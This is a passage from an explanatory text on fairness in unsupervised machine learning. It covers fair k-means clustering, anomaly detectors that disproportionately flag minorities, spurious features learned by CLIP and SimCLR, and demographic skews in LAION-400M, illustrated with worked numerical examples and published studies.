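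Suppose the supermarket wants to staff a help desk at two times of day and uses k-means to choose them. Half of the majority group shops at noon and half at 4 pm, while the minority shops at 8 pm. In hours after noon, the positions are 0, 4 and 8. If the minority's share is p, two arrangements are worth comparing:

- If the minority has its own cluster, the majority shares a centre at 2 pm. Every majority customer is two hours from it, so the average squared distance over all customers is 4(1 − p).
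- If the minority shares a cluster with the 4 pm shoppers, the noon shoppers have a centre to themselves. The average is 16p(1 − p) / (1 + p).

Suppose a shop uses k-means with two clusters to choose when to staff its help desk. Half of the majority customers shop at noon and half at 4 pm, while the minority customers shop at 8 pm. K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest average squared distance between customers and their cluster's centre, so it gives the minority its own cluster only when they are more than 1/3 of customers. If they are 10%, the average is 3.6 with a separate minority cluster and 1.3 when the minority is merged with the 4 pm shoppers, so k-means merges them. Their shared centre is at about 4:44 pm, because the 4 pm shoppers outnumber the minority by 4.5 to 1. Help is therefore available 44 minutes from when the 4 pm shoppers come, but more than three hours from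 when the minority customers do.

Lloyd's algorithm can stop at either arrangement, depending on where the centres start, because another round of its two steps would improve neither. Analysts commonly try many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total, which here is the merger.

Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, measured such gaps in real data by running k-means from 200 different starting points. They compared groups by the average squared distance between members and their cluster centres. In census records of 48,842 Americans, this average was up to 15% higher for women than for men, and up to four times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander people as for white people. In credit records, it was up to 12% higher for less educated people. The researchers did not vary the groups' shares of the data, so they could not separate the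 effect of a group's size from the effect of how spread out its members are.

### Two aims for fair clustering

Socially fair clustering applies the idea behind Fair PCA to clusters, though it normally uses each group's full cost rather than its excess. It solves

minimise max(average cost of A, average cost of B)

Ghadiri and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, assigns records to the nearest centre as usual, but then places the centres to minimise the average squared distance between records and their centres for the group where that average is largest. Each new centre lies on the line between the two groups' averages within the cluster. With two groups, the method equalised the groups' average squared distances in the census and credit data and came within 1% of doing so for the face pictures. The average squared distance across all records rose by at most 4.1%, and the running time by 4%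 to 8%.

Balanced clustering has a different aim, which is to mix the groups within every cluster. For two groups, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, define a cluster's balance as

min(A's members / B's members, B's members / A's members)

A cluster with equal numbers from both groups has a balance of 1, and one containing a single group has a balance of 0. The balance of a clustering is that of its least balanced cluster, and it can't exceed the balance of the dataset. The method minimises the usual clustering objective subject to a minimum balance. It first forms small mixed sets called fairlets, then clusters the fairlets. In the supermarket example, each fairlet might hold one minority customer and nine majority customers.

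*Fair Algorithms for Clustering* (2019) generalised this to upper and lower limits on each group's share of a cluster. It also allowed groups to overlap, so a customer can count as both a woman and a pensioner. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) sets all the limits with one tolerance for how far a cluster may depart from the overall proportions.

The two aims can pull in opposite directions, as the help-desk example shows. With the minority at 10%, the best solutions are:

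| Method | Centres | Minority's average cost | Majority's average cost | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary k-means | noon and 4:44 pm | 10.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Socially fair | noon and 6:21 pm | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Fully balanced | 12:48 pm and 4:24 pm | 32.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Socially fair clustering still merges the minority with the 4 pm shoppers, but it moves their shared centre to a compromise position. Balanced clustering has to put half of the minority with the noon shoppers, even though the other centre is much nearer, which triples the minority's average cost. *Fair Clustering* (2024) defines the price of fairness as the cost of the best clustering that meets a constraint divided by the cost of the best one without it. Here, full balance has a price of 3.6 / 1.3, or about 2.75.

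The balanced result is absurd for choosing help-desk hours. But if the supermarket sent a discount to everyone in the noon cluster, ordinary or socially fair clustering would give it to half of the majority and none of the minority, a disparate impact ratio of 0. Balanced clustering would give it to half of each group, a ratio of 1. In *Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering*, Gorantla, Gowda and colleagues (2022) distinguish between poor quality of service, which socially fair clustering addresses, and representational harm, which they associate with uneven proportions in clusters. The choice between socially fair and balanced clustering depends on whether people are affected by their distance from the centre or by the cluster they belong to.

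The conflict also appears in real data. When Ghadiri and colleagues compared Fair-Lloyd with a balanced method on the census and credit records, the balanced method did not equalise the groups' costs, and Fair-Lloyd did not balance the clusters. In *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (2023), Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues proved that for some datasets no clustering can meet both a balance requirement and a social fairness requirement.

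*Welfare-Centric Clustering* (Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern, 2025) proposes a compromise that scores each group on a weighted sum of its members' distances and how far its share of each cluster falls outside set limits. The program then minimises either the highest group score or the sum of the scores. A remote set of people can therefore keep their own cluster while the groups are mixed elsewhere. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh distance against imbalance, and that depends on what the clusters are for.

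### The need for group labels

All of these remedies require someone to say who belongs to which group, which many organisations can't do. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* notes that the law may forbid them to collect sensitive attributes, that someone may have removed them from the data, and that a disadvantaged group may not correspond to any single column. Chierichetti and colleagues show that ignoring a protected attribute can produce very unbalanced clusters, so a method that guarantees balance has to use the attribute, even though this looks odd in a system that is supposed to ignore it.

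Balanced clustering is much closer to direct discrimination than Fair PCA or socially fair clustering. It uses each person's group to decide which cluster they join, so two people with identical shopping habits can end up in different clusters because of their ethnicity or sex. It also has no obvious rule for new customers, since assigning each one to the nearest centre would undo the balance. Fair PCA uses group labels only to choose the directions, and can then reduce a new customer's record without knowing their group. Socially fair clustering can likewise assign a new customer to the nearest centre without knowing their group.

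Fair PCA doesn't need a label for every record either. It uses only each group's covariance matrix, which an organisation could estimate from a smaller survey where people volunteer their ethnicity or religion. The organisation could then apply the resulting directions to the full dataset. However, the survey would have to be representative within each group, and volunteer samples often are not.

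Some methods need no labels. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (2023) discusses several. Typically, if n people share k centres, any n/k people who are close together are entitled to a centre nearby. This rule protects groups that nobody has named, but only large ones. With two help-desk times, a group must include half of all customers to qualify, so the rule does not protect a minority of 10%. A group of that size would just qualify if there were ten help-desk times.

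Labels also limit the protection to the groups on the list. Even if errors are equal for men and women and across ethnic groups, they can still differ for the women of one ethnic group. An analyst can add such combinations, but each has fewer records than the groups it combines, and the original Fair PCA algorithm may need up to one extra dimension for every group after the first. Analysts can't list a group they haven't thought of, but they can search without labels for the records that the reduction represents worst and treat them as a group in Fair PCA.

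## How anomaly detectors flag people for being rare

Anomaly detectors often flag as suspicious the same records that dimension reduction reconstructs worst, and these may belong to a group that needs protection. Banks use such detectors to find fraud, health insurers to find false claims and social networks to find fake accounts, usually because they have few confirmed cases to learn from. They hope that unusual behaviour signals risk. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, point out that minorities are rare by definition, so a search for rare records tends to flag their members even when they are no more likely than others to have done wrong. If an organisation can investigate only a fixed number of people, wrongly flagging minority members also makes it miss offenders in the majority.

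### Two ways to score a record

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and then tries to restore it. It works much like PCA, but can also follow curved patterns. If x̂ is the restored version of a record x, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

score(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Training the detector, like fitting PCA, minimises the total error over all records, so a small group again has little influence. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* that the detector then tends to mistake the group's normal records for anomalies.

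In the meat and fish example, PCA's average error was 9 for group B and 1 for group A. If spending follows a normal distribution and the shop flags the 5% of customers with the largest errors, it will flag about 40% of group B and 1% of group A.

The one-class method trains a network φ to place all the records as close as possible to a single centre c. The score is the distance from that centre:

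score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

In the simplest version there is no network, and the centre is the average of the records.

### A bank that flags its whole minority

Suppose a bank looks for fraud using only the number of transfers each customer makes abroad per month. Of its 1,000 customers, 950 make almost none. The other 50, mostly immigrants who support relatives, make about 10 each. None of the transfers is fraudulent.

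In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 people, the 950 in the majority each have a value of 0 and the 50 in the minority each have a value of 10. The centre is the mean, (950 × 0 + 50 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.5, so each majority member is 0.5 from the centre and each minority member is 9.5 from it.

A rule that flags the top 5% flags all 50 members of the minority and nobody else. If a fraudster took over a majority customer's account and made six transfers a month, the account's distance would be only 5.5, and the bank would miss the fraud.

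With 500 customers in each group, the centre would be 5 and everyone would be about 5 away from it, so neither group would stand out. In general, if one group's share of the data is p, that group is 10(1 − p) from the centre and the other is 10p, so the smaller group is further away. Shekhar and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation with two groups. As they made one group smaller relative to the other, its scores rose and the detector flagged a larger share of its members.

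Equal numbers from each group remove the disparity but don't make this a good detector. The account with six fraudulent transfers would be only 1 from the centre, so it would look like the most normal account in the bank. Two centres, at 0 and 10, would work better, because honest customers in both groups would be close to one of them and the fraudulent account would be 4 away from the nearer one.

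A better sample would help only if the current one misrepresents the target population. Suppose half of the city's customers send money abroad, but the bank took its 1,000 records from branches where few do. If the bank used the centre of 0.5 to flag 5% of the whole city, it would flag 10% of those who send money abroad and nobody else. Weighting the sample to match the city would move the centre to 5 and remove the disparity. But if only 5% of the city's customers send money abroad, the sample already matches the city, and weighting would change nothing.

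A group must also differ from the majority in some recorded feature. Fifty left-handed customers who never send money abroad would be just as rare, but the bank's rule would not single them out.

### Who stands out in pictures of faces

In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) tested both methods on 63,233 pictures of faces. About 50,000 came from CelebA, a collection of mostly film, television and music stars, and the rest came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which also includes politicians, athletes and criminals. The pictures were labelled for 111 attributes, such as sex, hair colour and glasses, so the two detectors gave 222 results. For each result, they calculated a disparate impact ratio and used the ratio or its inverse, whichever was larger, so a value of 2 can mean that a detector flagged a group twice as often as everyone else or half as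 often.

Over 70% of the ratios between a group's flagging rate and everyone else's were below 1.2, which the researchers considered fair. The exceptions depended heavily on the combination of detector and data. In CelebA, the autoencoder flagged bearded men at about 3.2 times the rate for everyone else, but the ratio was only 1.3 with the one-class method. The pattern reversed for grey hair, with a ratio of 1.05 for the autoencoder and 2.4 for the one-class method. In the other collection, neither detector had a ratio above 1.1 for beards.

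Livanos and Davidson's *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* lists chubby people among the few groups that always fared badly. However, its appendix reports CelebA ratios for this group of 2.99 under the autoencoder and 1.16 under the one-class method, and 1.16 is within the fair range. People in hats are a better example, with ratios of 1.6 and 5.0.

The average ratio was 1.4 in CelebA and 1.13 in the more varied collection. The researchers think the detectors learned a narrow range of what is normal because CelebA contains a narrow selection of people. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two collections also differ in size and labelling.

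They proposed four causes of unfairness and measured how strongly each was correlated with the ratio across the attributes.

| Proposed cause | How they measured it | Autoencoder | One-class method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to compress | Group's reconstruction error compared with everyone else's | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Spurious features | Share of the error that comes from outside the face | 0.34 | 0.47 |
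| Unreliable labels | How often the attribute's label is wrong | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Group size | How unevenly the attribute splits the pictures | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Group size had the weakest correlation, although earlier work had attributed the unfairness to the small number of Black people in such collections. This is only weak evidence that size matters little, because the measure of group size gives the same value to an attribute that 5% of people have and one that 95% have, and the unfairness ratio doesn't show which of the two groups the detector flags more often. A group may also be hard to compress because it is small, in which case part of the effect of size appears in the first row. The strong correlation in that row is expected for the autoencoder, because its anomaly score is the reconstruction error.

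### Which detector fails under which bias

A better way to test a cause is to change it while keeping everything else the same. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, did this with two simulated groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, the same share of people (5% or 10%) were true anomalies. Five features indicated a person's group, five indicated real risk and five were irrelevant. The researchers then damaged one group's data in four ways and tried four detectors:

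- Local outlier factor (LOF) compares how tightly packed a record's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.
- Isolation forest cuts the data at random places and gives a high score to records that a few cuts can separate from the rest.
- The third detector was an ordinary autoencoder.
- FairOD is an autoencoder that Shekhar and colleagues adjusted to flag groups at equal rates.

| Damage to one group's data | Main failures | Reason |
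| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members missing | Isolation forest, and to a lesser extent the autoencoder, gave the group more false alarms | Random cuts quickly isolate thinly spread records, and a small group has little effect on the autoencoder's training |
| True anomalies missing | Under all four detectors, flags on the group were less often correct | The group had fewer true anomalies left to find, but the detectors kept flagging its members |
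| Noisier measurements | All four were unfair to the group if the anomalies were scattered | Noise gave ordinary members extreme values |
| Some members recorded as belonging to the other group, with altered features | LOF failed badly if the anomalies were clustered, and the autoencoder and FairOD also gave the group more false alarms | The group broke up into small clusters that resembled anomalies |

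The same damage could have opposite effects on different detectors. When random members of the smaller group were missing and the anomalies were clustered, isolation forest flagged that group too often, but LOF flagged it less often and gave more false alarms to the intact group. LOF compares each record with its neighbours, and the smaller group's normal members were so far apart that its anomalies didn't stand out much. FairOD worked well when members were missing, but not when group membership was recorded falsely. No detector was best in every case, and an analyst who doesn't know what is wrong with the data can't tell which one to choose.

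Ding and colleagues conclude that a detector can be unfair even when its data are accurate. If a group really is thinly spread, varied or made up of several subgroups, a detector will treat it much as it would if faulty data had made it look that way. They support this with proofs about LOF and isolation forest, and with a further simulation in which the groups had different rates of true anomalies from the start. The bank example also supports it, since the rule flags the whole minority even when the sample matches the city. LOF would probably not flag the minority there if it compared each customer with 20 neighbours, because all 20 would belong to the same tight cluster of 50.

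But the sample still matters. In the simulations, the unfairness generally grew as the researchers damaged the data more. Their study also can't show how often each fault occurs in practice, because they deliberately used only simulated people.

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) found related problems in real data. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, they trained six detectors on about 3,000 brain scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. When tested on other healthy people, all six wrongly marked more tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. More training data brought only modest gains, so they mainly blame the algorithms.

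The make-up of the training data may also matter. Scans from weaker, 1.5-tesla machines had the highest false-alarm rates, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of such scans in the training data and partly to lower image quality. The hospital's equipment could therefore make a healthy patient more likely to get a false alarm.

### Deleting people as noise

Detectors can also harm people whom nobody investigates. Analysts often run a detector on another model's training data and delete the records it flags, assuming they are errors. Livanos and Davidson describe this as perhaps the most common use of anomaly detection on images, and warn that a biased detector will leave some groups under-represented in that data.

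If the bank cleaned its data this way, it would delete all 50 minority customers. The next model would have no records of people who regularly send money abroad, and might flag any such customer as an error or a threat. A larger minority would take only slightly longer to remove. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers made 10 transfers a month. Deleting the top 5% would remove 50 of them, cutting their share from 10% to 5.3%. A second round would leave two or three. The data would look tidier after each round, and any later test that used it would leave out the deleted people.

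Some clustering programs discard a set number of records as outliers to keep them from distorting the clusters. *Facility Location and k-Median with Fair Outliers* (2025) compared how evenly such programs discard different groups, on a scale where 1 means even treatment. Methods that ignored group membership scored up to 1.25 on census data, 2 on bank data and 13 on an artificial dataset designed with known groups. A method that required even treatment stayed close to 1, and its clusters fitted the remaining records only slightly worse.

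*Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) uses deletion for a different purpose, to make exactly balanced clusters possible. If a dataset has 501 women and 500 men, for example, the program must leave out one woman to get equal numbers of women and men in every cluster. Leaving her out is harmless if the clusters only summarise the data, but if they determine who gets a discount, somebody has to decide whether she gets one.

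### Detectors adjusted for fairness

The simplest remedy is to rank each group separately and flag the same share of each. The bank would then flag about 48 majority customers and two or three from the minority. But it would have to use each customer's group to decide whom to flag, which may be direct discrimination. Shekhar and colleagues make this objection to FairLOF, a version of LOF that the survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes as a pioneering fair detector.

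Their own method, FairOD, uses the protected attribute only during training. It minimises

α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × ranking loss

The second term pushes the groups towards equal flag rates. Flagging people at random would also achieve this, so the third term penalises the detector for ranking the members of each group differently from an ordinary autoencoder, especially near the top of the ranking. In tests on four real and two simulated datasets, FairOD flagged the groups at nearly equal rates and was about as accurate as the ordinary autoencoder.

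These results depend on the ordinary detector ranking people sensibly within each group. FairOD can handle several protected attributes by adding a term for each, but Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not protect groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as Black women. Ding and colleagues argue that equal flag rates may also be the wrong aim if groups really differ in how often they offend. An organisation would need outside evidence of such a difference, since flags are not evidence of guilt.

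*Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) adapts the one-class method by adding a second network that predicts a person's group from the first network's representation. The first network is trained to make those predictions fail. The paper reports only a marginal loss of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues got much worse results when they tested three fair detectors, including FairOD and this one-class method, on four datasets. The fair detectors gave a true anomaly a higher score than a normal record 50% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On two sets of handwritten digit images, detectors that ignored fairness did so 65% to 86% of the time, but the share of true anomalies they found differed between the groups by 41 to 80 percentage points.

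The researchers conclude that existing methods give up either accuracy or fairness, but their evidence comes mostly from the digits. On the other two datasets, where the "anomalies" were people who had reoffended and celebrities labelled attractive, the detectors that ignored fairness also scored only 46% to 58%. FairOD was no better than guessing on the digits even when the groups were equal in size, so imbalance can't fully explain its poor results. The method may have been a poor fit for these datasets. Because results differed so much between the two sets of tests, an organisation should test a fair detector on its own data before relying on it.

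Wu and colleagues' alternative, FairAD, gives the small group more weight in the autoencoder's training and makes the two groups' representations more similar. It scored above 90% on the digits, with gaps of 4 to 7 points between the groups, but it scored only about 60% on the other two datasets.

A detector that learns only from normal records has no information about what each group's anomalies look like. *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* (Xiao, Tang and Fan, 2025) proves that, without further assumptions, no useful detector of this kind can guarantee equal flag rates or equal chances of catching true anomalies across groups. Such a detector can guarantee only equal false-alarm rates among normal people. With that guarantee, the bank's honest customers would be equally likely to face an investigation in either group, but the bank might still catch fraud more often in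 one group.

Their own method, also called FairAD, maps the normal records of every group onto the same compact distribution and flags records that fall in its sparse regions. To go beyond equal false-alarm rates, they assume that anomalies develop gradually out of normal records. This is reasonable for a machine part that wears out, one of their examples, but less so for a fraudster who imitates honest customers. They report that the method balances accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods, whether group sizes are equal or skewed.

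Other researchers have changed the definition of fairness or the type of data. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires that a person's result would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. The method has to generate the record each person would have had in that group, and nobody can directly check whether it is right. *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection Through Disentanglement* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses networks of connected people and limits the correlation between the reconstruction error and a predicted sensitive attribute. Predictions could help where group labels are missing, but they are probably least reliable for the groups with the fewest records.

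## What image models learn from unlabelled pictures

A person chose the single feature that the bank's fraud detector used. An image model develops its own features from pixels during training, so nobody knows in advance which aspects of a picture it will respond to. Rather than train such a model themselves, organisations usually download one that a laboratory trained on millions of pictures, then use a much smaller dataset of their own to build a downstream system on its representation. If the representation is skewed, every system built on it may inherit the fault.

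### Matching two crops of one picture

SimCLR is a well-known method for training an image model without labels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program makes two altered copies of every picture in a batch, each with a random crop, changed colours and some blur.
2. A neural network turns each copy into a list of numbers.
3. The program compares the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
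4. It adjusts the network so that copies of the same picture become more similar and copies of different pictures become less similar.

The penalty for one copy is

loss = −log( exp(s₁/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) )

Here s₁ is the copy's similarity to its partner, and the sum covers the partner and every other copy in the batch. The setting τ, often about 0.1, controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner.

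The network can lower this loss by learning any feature that survives the cropping and distinguishes the picture from the others, whether or not that feature is useful later. Suppose a picture shows an angler holding up a salmon, and both crops include the angler. If the angler alone gives the copies a similarity of 0.8, and 100 other copies have a similarity of 0, the probability of picking the right partner is 97%. Learning the salmon's markings might raise the similarity to 0.9 and the probability to 99%. Random guessing has a loss of about 4.6. Recognizing the angler reduces the loss to 0.03, and learning the salmon's markings reduces it by only another 0.02, so training does little to make the network represent fish.

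The result depends on the sample. If the dataset had many pictures of the same angler with different fish, the model could no longer identify a picture by the angler alone and would have to use the fish too.

### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network turns pictures into lists of numbers, and another turns captions into lists of the same length. For a batch of n pairs, the program calculates the similarity between every picture and every caption, giving n² similarities. Training raises the n similarities between pictures and their own captions and lowers the rest, using the same kind of loss as SimCLR.

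Training a network to match pictures with their captions rewards it for using anything in a picture that helps to identify the caption. Printed words and faces are often good clues. A person's apparent sex or ethnicity is also a clue if the captions in the sample use different words for different groups. This link between group and wording need not exist in the target population. For example, if pictures of Middle Eastern men reach the dataset mostly through war reporting, a network that connects such men with weapons will match captions better than one that doesn't.

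Once CLIP is trained, a user can sort pictures without collecting any labels. The user types descriptions such as "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a fish", and CLIP assigns each picture to the most similar one. This method, called zero-shot classification, has no later training stage in which a developer might correct a false link.

### Printed marks on chest X-rays

A model can give right answers for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's cues. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for this effect in models trained without task labels. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*,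 an announcement from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin.

In the preprint, the researchers simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients were available. They took 535 chest X-rays from a collection on GitHub, 342 of them from people with COVID-19. They added 2,597 X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had gathered between 1992 and 2015, none of which could show the disease. They ran them all through PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on radiology pictures and captions, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting representation.

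The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%, but its performance differed greatly between sources. It made no errors on the NIH scans, but it gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 uninfected test patients (40%) from the GitHub collection. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, and even 23% would be a serious problem in a clinic.

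The cause was the letters and other marks that hospitals print on X-rays. In the NIH scans these marks were usually in the upper right corner, and the classifier treated them as evidence of health. The scans of uninfected patients in the GitHub collection had different marks, so they lacked this evidence.

This is the same fault as in the merged debt records described earlier, where any difference between two sources became a clue to debt. About 94% of the uninfected patients in the training data came from the NIH, so almost any classifier would have gained from recognising the source. Kauffmann and colleagues did not repeat the X-ray test with a different representation, so it is hard to say how much of the fault began in PubMedCLIP. They did show that PubMedCLIP made the source easy to recognise. In a chart of its representation, the scans grouped more clearly by source than by illness.

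The researchers found the gap because they knew where each scan came from. If the scans had come from a rich hospital and a poor one, and nobody had recorded which came from where, the poor hospital's patients could have received most of the false alarms while overall accuracy still looked good.

### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

Kauffmann and colleagues found the printed marks with BiLRP, a method that explains why a model gives two pictures similar representations. It measures similarity as a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

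similarity = Σ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of picture x. BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network. At each layer, LRP divides a neuron's value among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for every Φₖ in both pictures and then combines the results:

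BiLRP = Σ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each pixel's contribution in one picture by each pixel's contribution in the other. This gives a table with one value for each pair of pixels. The researchers add up these values over larger patches and draw the results as lines between the two pictures.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and each scan has only two regions, the printed letters and the lungs.

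| | From the letters | From the lungs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan 1, first number | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Scan 1, second number | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scan 2, first number | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Scan 2, second number | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The similarity is 4 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 22. Pairing the letters in one scan with the letters in the other contributes 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 12, more than half. Pairing the lungs contributes only 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, and pairing letters with lungs contributes the remaining 7. For real pairs of COVID-19 scans, BiLRP likewise traced the similarity to the annotations that both scans contained.

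The calculation doesn't require labels, a record of where a scan came from or a downstream task, but a person must look at the drawing and recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant. This is easy when the region contains printed letters on an X-ray. If the lines joined two faces, the viewer could not tell whether the network had responded to expression, age or skin colour.

### Trucks, fish and factory parts

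The researchers then tested four general-purpose models on two sets of pictures from ImageNet, one with 8 kinds of truck and the other with 16 kinds of fish. The models were CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised model trained on ImageNet's labels. Like SimCLR, Barlow Twins matches altered copies of a picture, but it uses a different method to keep the network from giving every picture the same list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's representation.

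| Model | Trucks | Trucks with a logo added | Fish | Fish pictures that include people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks came partly from a text logo in the corner of both pictures. When the researchers put a similar logo on every truck, CLIP fell from first place to second, behind the supervised model, and 55% of its errors were other trucks classed as garbage trucks. The other models barely changed. Random crops usually cut off the corners of a picture, which is probably why SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not use the logo.

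For fish, the similarity in all three unsupervised models came mainly from the people holding them, specifically the face in CLIP and the body in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The researchers therefore tested the classifiers on pictures that included people, weighted so that a person's presence no longer indicated particular species. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, but only 2 on pictures without people, so the people probably caused the larger drop. SimCLR's loss is harder to interpret, because its accuracy was just as low (78.4%) on pictures without people. But over 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were guesses at one of the six species that people most often hold up in the original pictures, compared with 55% for the supervised model.

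The last experiment was on anomaly detection in factories. A simple detector called D2Neighbors scored each product photograph by how much its pixels differed from those of the most similar defect-free examples. The researchers chose five products for which it worked well, including pills and toothbrushes. Then they switched to better software for shrinking the photographs, which removed some fine-grained noise. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, because its scores had depended partly on that noise. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also became less accurate.

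Once the researchers knew the cause, the repairs were simple. They switched off the five parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text. This raised its accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without lowering its accuracy on the original pictures. Switching off 20 parts lowered both figures to 81.2%. Blurring the factory photographs before training restored the detectors' performance. A repair to the shared model reaches every system built on it, so it does not have to be repeated for each classifier.

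These experiments show that unsupervised models pick up irrelevant features, and that ordinary accuracy tests can miss this. None of the experiments measured how a model treats different groups of people.

### An association test for images

Evidence on social groups came earlier, from Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. They adapted a test for word representations that Caliskan had earlier developed with other colleagues, based on a psychological test of how quickly people pair up concepts. The image version compares two sets of target pictures, X and Y, such as men and women, with two sets of attribute pictures, A and B, such as offices and family scenes. For each target picture w, it calculates

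s(w) = average similarity to the pictures in A − average similarity to the pictures in B

The effect size is then

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target pictures

Suppose pictures of men are on average 0.06 more similar to offices than to family scenes, the figure for pictures of women is 0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.05. Then the effect size d is (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. To check whether chance could explain a result, the test divides the target pictures into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the one between the original sets.

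Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet without its labels: SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, and iGPT, which predicts the next pixel in a picture much as a language model predicts the next word. Both associated men with careers and women with family (d = 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2). In a test with modern pictures of weapons and tools, both associated Black people with weapons and White people with tools (0.88 and 1.28). iGPT also associated thin people with pleasant pictures much more strongly than it did fat people (1.67).

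Eight of the 15 human biases tested appeared in at least one of the two models. A result counted as a bias if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, so about 3 of the 30 results would have counted even if neither model had any bias. That is too few to explain the overall pattern, but enough to make any single borderline result unreliable. Several tests also used fewer than ten pictures per group. One of these tested whether pictures of Black people were further from pleasant pictures than pictures of White people were. It found no significant bias, but with only six pictures of each group, this is weak evidence that none exists.

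The results also depend on which pictures the researchers use. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that this is true of social bias in CLIP generally, and that bias in a pre-trained model may not carry over to the models that developers build on it.

### The LAION-400M audit

Steed and Caliskan suspected that the biases came from the way people appear in pictures on the web, but they could not check this against a full count of the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides such a count for a public dataset of about 400 million captioned web pictures, which developers have used to train CLIP models. The dataset is a list of links, and some no longer worked, so the researchers recovered about 376 million of the captioned pictures.

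The researchers used a detection program to draw a box around every person it could find, and discarded boxes too small to label. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of several million boxes. The researchers trained classifiers mostly on the boxes where all three labels matched, then used those classifiers to label the whole dataset.

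Men appeared in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. About 28% of the boxes showed people whom the classifier labelled White, four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. The classifier detected no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes.

The researchers then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. For each group, they calculated

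relative change = (group's share of the crime pictures / group's share of the dataset) − 1

| Group | Relative change |
| --- | --- |
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| Black people | +51% |
| Southeast Asian people | +20% |
| Latino people | +19% |
| South Asian people | +13% |
| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

A change of +206% means Middle Eastern people's share of the crime pictures was about three times their share of the dataset. If they made up 2% of the dataset, for example, they would make up about 6% of the crime pictures.

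The figures don't show that a caption accused the person in the picture, because the list includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "battery" as well as "terrorist" and "thief". Some of the pictures may show victims, lawyers, or phone batteries with a person in view. This matters less for training, because CLIP learns from words and pictures that occur together, whatever the caption meant.

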